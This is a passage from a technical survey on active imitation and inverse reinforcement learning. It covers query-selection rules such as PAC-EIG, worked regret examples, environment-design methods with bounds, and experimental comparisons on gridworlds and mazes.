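|---|---|---|
| Action label | One choice, possibly in a state the expert would never enter | The learner reaches the state |
| Demonstration from a chosen start | All the expert's choices along its own route | Somebody puts the expert in that state |
| Demonstration under chosen dynamics | The expert's choices when actions have different consequences | Somebody changes the environment |

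Which request takes the least effort from the expert depends on how that effort is counted. At ten decisions per second, a minute of driving contains 600 choices, and most people would rather drive for a minute than label 600 snapshots. According to *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024), no method can improve on behaviour cloning in general if every demonstration counts as the same amount of effort. If effort is counted per labelled state instead, labelling states the learner itself reaches can take provably less effort than behaviour cloning, provided that mistakes are easy to recover from.

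### Choosing the starting state

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that knows everything about the environment except the reward. The expert makes mistakes, taking action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(β·Q(s,a)), where Q is the optimal action value and β is a known number that is higher for a more careful expert. The learner starts with a probability distribution over rewards. After each demonstration, it raises the probability of the rewards that make the expert's actions more likely, then chooses the state where the next demonstration starts.

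The learner aims for a policy that loses less than ε with probability at least 1−δ. This probability reflects the learner's beliefs about the reward, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the initial distribution and the assumed β.

Requesting the demonstration that would be most informative about the current policy's regret can fail badly. For example, a state might have one action worth 0 and two others, one worth 50 and the other −100, where the learner doesn't know which is which. The learner takes the safe action, because guessing between the other two would earn −25 on average. Its regret is then certain to be 50, so this rule gives no value to a demonstration there, although watching the expert would probably gain the learner 50.

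The paper's method, PAC-EIG (EIG stands for expected information gain), compares the policy's action with each alternative separately. The immediate regret relative to an action a is

max(0, Q(s,a) − Q(s,π(s))),

where π(s) is the action of the current policy. The learner sorts these numbers into three classes: zero, positive but below (1−γ)ε, and at least (1−γ)ε, where γ is the discount factor. In the example, the immediate regret relative to each risky action is either 0 or 50, so the uncertainty is visible again.

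The learner samples many rewards from its current distribution and simulates the expert under each one from every possible start. It picks the start whose demonstration would, on average, most reduce its uncertainty about the classes. This average reduction is zero for any start from which the simulated expert behaves the same way under every sampled reward.

The guarantee follows in three steps:

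1. If no policy meets the target yet, there is a state where the learner's action is at least (1−γ)ε worse than the best one with probability at least δ/S.
2. Between queries, the learner uses the action most likely to be optimal in each state, so that action is also optimal with probability at least 1/A. The expert would behave differently in the two cases, so one label there is expected to give at least δ(1−e^{−β(1−γ)ε})²/(4A²(A−1)³S) units of information.
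3. The initial uncertainty about the classes is at most log 3·SA(A−1), so it runs out.

Dividing the two quantities bounds the expected number of queries by

4·log 3·S²A³(A−1)⁴/(δ(1−e^{−β(1−γ)ε})²).

For one of the paper's gridworlds, with 100 states, 5 actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is about 9 trillion queries, while the best version of the method needed about 50. The bound is useful mainly because it proves that the learner cannot keep asking useless questions forever.

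### Rules that ask the wrong question

Some earlier rules keep requesting uninformative demonstrations. Kweon and co-authors (2023) request demonstrations from wherever the expert's actions are hardest to predict. One of the gridworlds contains a jail that the agent can't leave. All actions there are equally good, so the expert picks among them uniformly at random, and its actions stay just as unpredictable after any number of demonstrations. The rule selected the jail every time, so the demonstrations provided no useful information. PAC-EIG found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs.

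Lopes and co-authors (2009) look for the state where the learner is least sure of the expert's action probabilities. This criterion can favour a state where the best action is already known. In an example from Bajgar and colleagues, a state where one action is worth 5 or 7 and the other is worth 1 scores 1.0, while a state where the best action is uncertain scores 0.86.

The example is weaker than it looks. With β = 2, the expert takes the better action either 99.97% or 99.9994% of the time, and the score counts these as two different policies. But the experiments use a version of the score that sorts probabilities into ten buckets, where both should fall in the same bucket and the score would be zero. The objection still holds when the actions are closer in value. If the better action leads by either 0.5 or 1, the expert takes it 73% or 88% of the time, which fall in different buckets.

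Brown et al. (2018) query the expert at the state where the current policy could lose the most. Suppose one state has two actions with rewards +2 and −2, both actions lead to a second state with rewards +10 and −10, and the learner doesn't know which action gives which reward. With γ = 0.9, it could lose 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22 from the first state and 20 from the second, so the rule selects the first. If episodes are equally likely to start in either state, querying the first lowers the expected regret from 10.5 to 9.5, while querying the second would lower it to 1. This problem arises only when the expert labels single actions, because a full demonstration from the first state also passes through the second.

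This rule also did well in practice, roughly matching the new methods in a gridworld where episodes could start anywhere. PAC-EIG was clearly better only when episodes began in one of two states, and only in a version that weights each state by how often the policy visits it. In that setting, the unweighted version, which the theorem covers, did about as well as the rule of Brown and co-authors.

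### Why one environment leaves the reward open

The environment limits what the expert's choices can reveal, however well the learner chooses its starts. Suppose the expert chooses between the carrot, worth c, and a path that reaches the treasure, worth t, with probability p. If β is 1, the log-odds that the expert chooses the carrot are c − pt. With c = 5.5, t = 10 and p = 0.5, the learner could infer only that c − 0.5t = 0.5, even from unlimited demonstrations, and a carrot worth 3 and a treasure worth 5 would fit just as well.

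Now suppose someone improves the path so that it succeeds nine times in ten. The expert's log-odds become 5.5 − 9 = −3.5. This gives a second equation, and only c = 5.5 and t = 10 satisfy both.

A learner with full control over the tasks needs very few of them. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), the learner builds an environment where the agent can stay in its state or move to a reference state worth zero, and adds a known reward to each state. A perfect expert stays only if the sum of the known and unknown rewards is not negative, so each task halves the range of possible rewards in every state at once. Seven tasks are enough to estimate rewards between −1 and 1 to within 0.01.

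Usually the learner has to choose from a limited list of environments. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) choose the environment where the best policy under the learner's current beliefs has the highest expected regret. This worked well in their experiments, but they give no bound on the number of demonstrations needed.

### Picking the next environment

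Villin and colleagues do give one. They assume that the reward is linear in known features, with an unknown parameter vector θ, and that the expert maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The learner knows the number η that sets the size of this bonus. In each of n rounds, it picks an environment from the list and watches m demonstrations there. It then chooses the θ that minimises the expert's total shortfall over all rounds. This shortfall is a softened version of the one CATY-IRL computes.

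For every environment P, the learner works out a matrix H_P, the second derivative of the best achievable value with respect to θ. It measures how much the expert's behaviour would change if the reward changed in a given direction. On the two paths with η = 1, if c rises by x and t by y, the information is

q(1−q)·(x − py)²,

where q is the probability that the expert takes the carrot. At p = 0.5, raising c by 0.5 and t by 1 gives zero, because this change leaves the expert's choice as it was.

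Adding up the matrices of all rounds so far gives H_k, which determines a confidence set for θ. The set is an ellipsoid around the current estimate, narrow in the directions that the demonstrations have pinned down and long in the others. The learner next picks the environment with the largest gain,

g_k(P) = max over directions v of (vᵀH_P v)/(vᵀH_k v).

In environment P, a policy that is optimal for the estimated reward loses at most g_k(P) times the squared radius of the ellipsoid. The rule therefore has the expert demonstrate in the environment where the learned reward has the weakest guarantee.

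The environment that differs most from earlier ones is not always the most informative. Suppose all demonstrations so far come from p = 0.5. For the direction they leave undetermined, the formula gives 0.0024 at p = 0.6, 0.0066 at p = 0.75 and 0.0046 at p = 0.9. The value is lower at p = 0.9 than at p = 0.75 because the expert takes the p = 0.9 path 97% of the time, and such predictable choices reveal little about the reward.

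The confidence set is valid only once the learner has some information in every direction that the list can reveal, so the learner first cycles through the whole list. After that, the largest loss in any listed environment is

Õ(d*·d_U/(nm)),

where d_U is the number of reward directions that the list can reveal, and d* is d_U adjusted for how noisy the demonstrations are. The result requires that m is not too large and that the warm-up takes at most half the rounds. As in Dually Regularized AIL, the loss grows with the square of the error, so it shrinks in proportion to 1/(nm) and not its square root.

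Cycling through the list throughout gives a bound of d*·|𝒫|/(nm) by the same analysis, where |𝒫| is the length of the list. Choosing actively therefore improves the bound only if the list is longer than d_U. In an environment outside the list, an additional error may never disappear, because good behaviour there can depend on parts of the reward that no listed environment reveals.

### A thousand unseen environments

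In the main experiment, the learner had ten environments with 20 states and 5 actions, and received 100 demonstrations of 100 steps. Villin and colleagues then computed the largest loss over 1,000 new, randomly generated environments. The table gives this loss times 100, averaged over 20 runs. In the "even" lists, all pairs of environments differed by about the same amount, while in the "uneven" lists some environments were close to the rest and others were isolated.

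| Method | Even list | Uneven list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Cycling for a third of the rounds, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Method of Kleine Buening and colleagues | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

On the even lists, nearly all of the improvement comes from using several environments. Actively choosing among them adds only 9% over cycling through them, compared with 36% on the uneven lists. A reward learned from demonstrations in a single environment transferred worse than a copied policy, which weakens the usual argument for learning rewards in that setting.

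The theorem explains little of this. With η = 20 and episodes of 100 steps, its warm-up condition takes at least ten million rounds to meet, and the experiment ran for 100. Each list had ten environments and the reward had 100 parameters, so d_U was probably greater than ten, in which case cycling through the list has the better bound.

In a second experiment with 100 mazes, active choice from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. It often picked mazes where the expert couldn't reach any goal. The expert moved at random in those mazes, which showed that all the cells it could reach were worth the same.

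### Adding unknown transitions

Both methods assume that the learner knows how every environment responds to actions and how noisy the expert is. Bajgar and colleagues' method also needs a prior over rewards, and Villin and colleagues' method needs the features. If the assumed noise level is slightly wrong, the learned reward has an extra loss that grows with the square of the mismatch, and more demonstrations don't remove it.

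Unknown transitions are a bigger problem, because errors in the estimated transitions again cause errors in the inferred reward. If the learner estimates the two success probabilities as 0.55 and 0.85 instead of 0.5 and 0.9, the two equations give a treasure worth 13.3 instead of 10 and a carrot worth 7.8 instead of 5.5. If the true probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6 and the learner estimates both as 0.55, the equations contradict each other. The learner therefore needs more accurate estimates when the environments are more alike.

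A combined method would therefore need a confidence set that also covers the error in the transition model, and a selection rule that accounts for this error. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) makes a start by splitting the loss in a new environment into a part from its transitions and a part from the estimated reward. But it uses previously collected data, so its learner doesn't explore.

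The learner would also have to explore every environment it might choose. With 20 states, 5 actions and 100 steps, the reward-free bound of Ménard and co-authors is 2 billion episodes per environment for a loss of 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. The number of episodes would grow with the length of the list, though the number of demonstrations might not. Pooling data could save many episodes where environments share most of their transitions, as mazes that differ by one wall do.

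A learner that can start the expert in any state can probably start there itself, which is close to having a simulator. With only forward interaction, the learner would have to reach a state and hand control to the expert there. It would have to weigh how much a demonstration from that state would reveal against the probability of reaching it, much as AceIRL weights its confidence widths.
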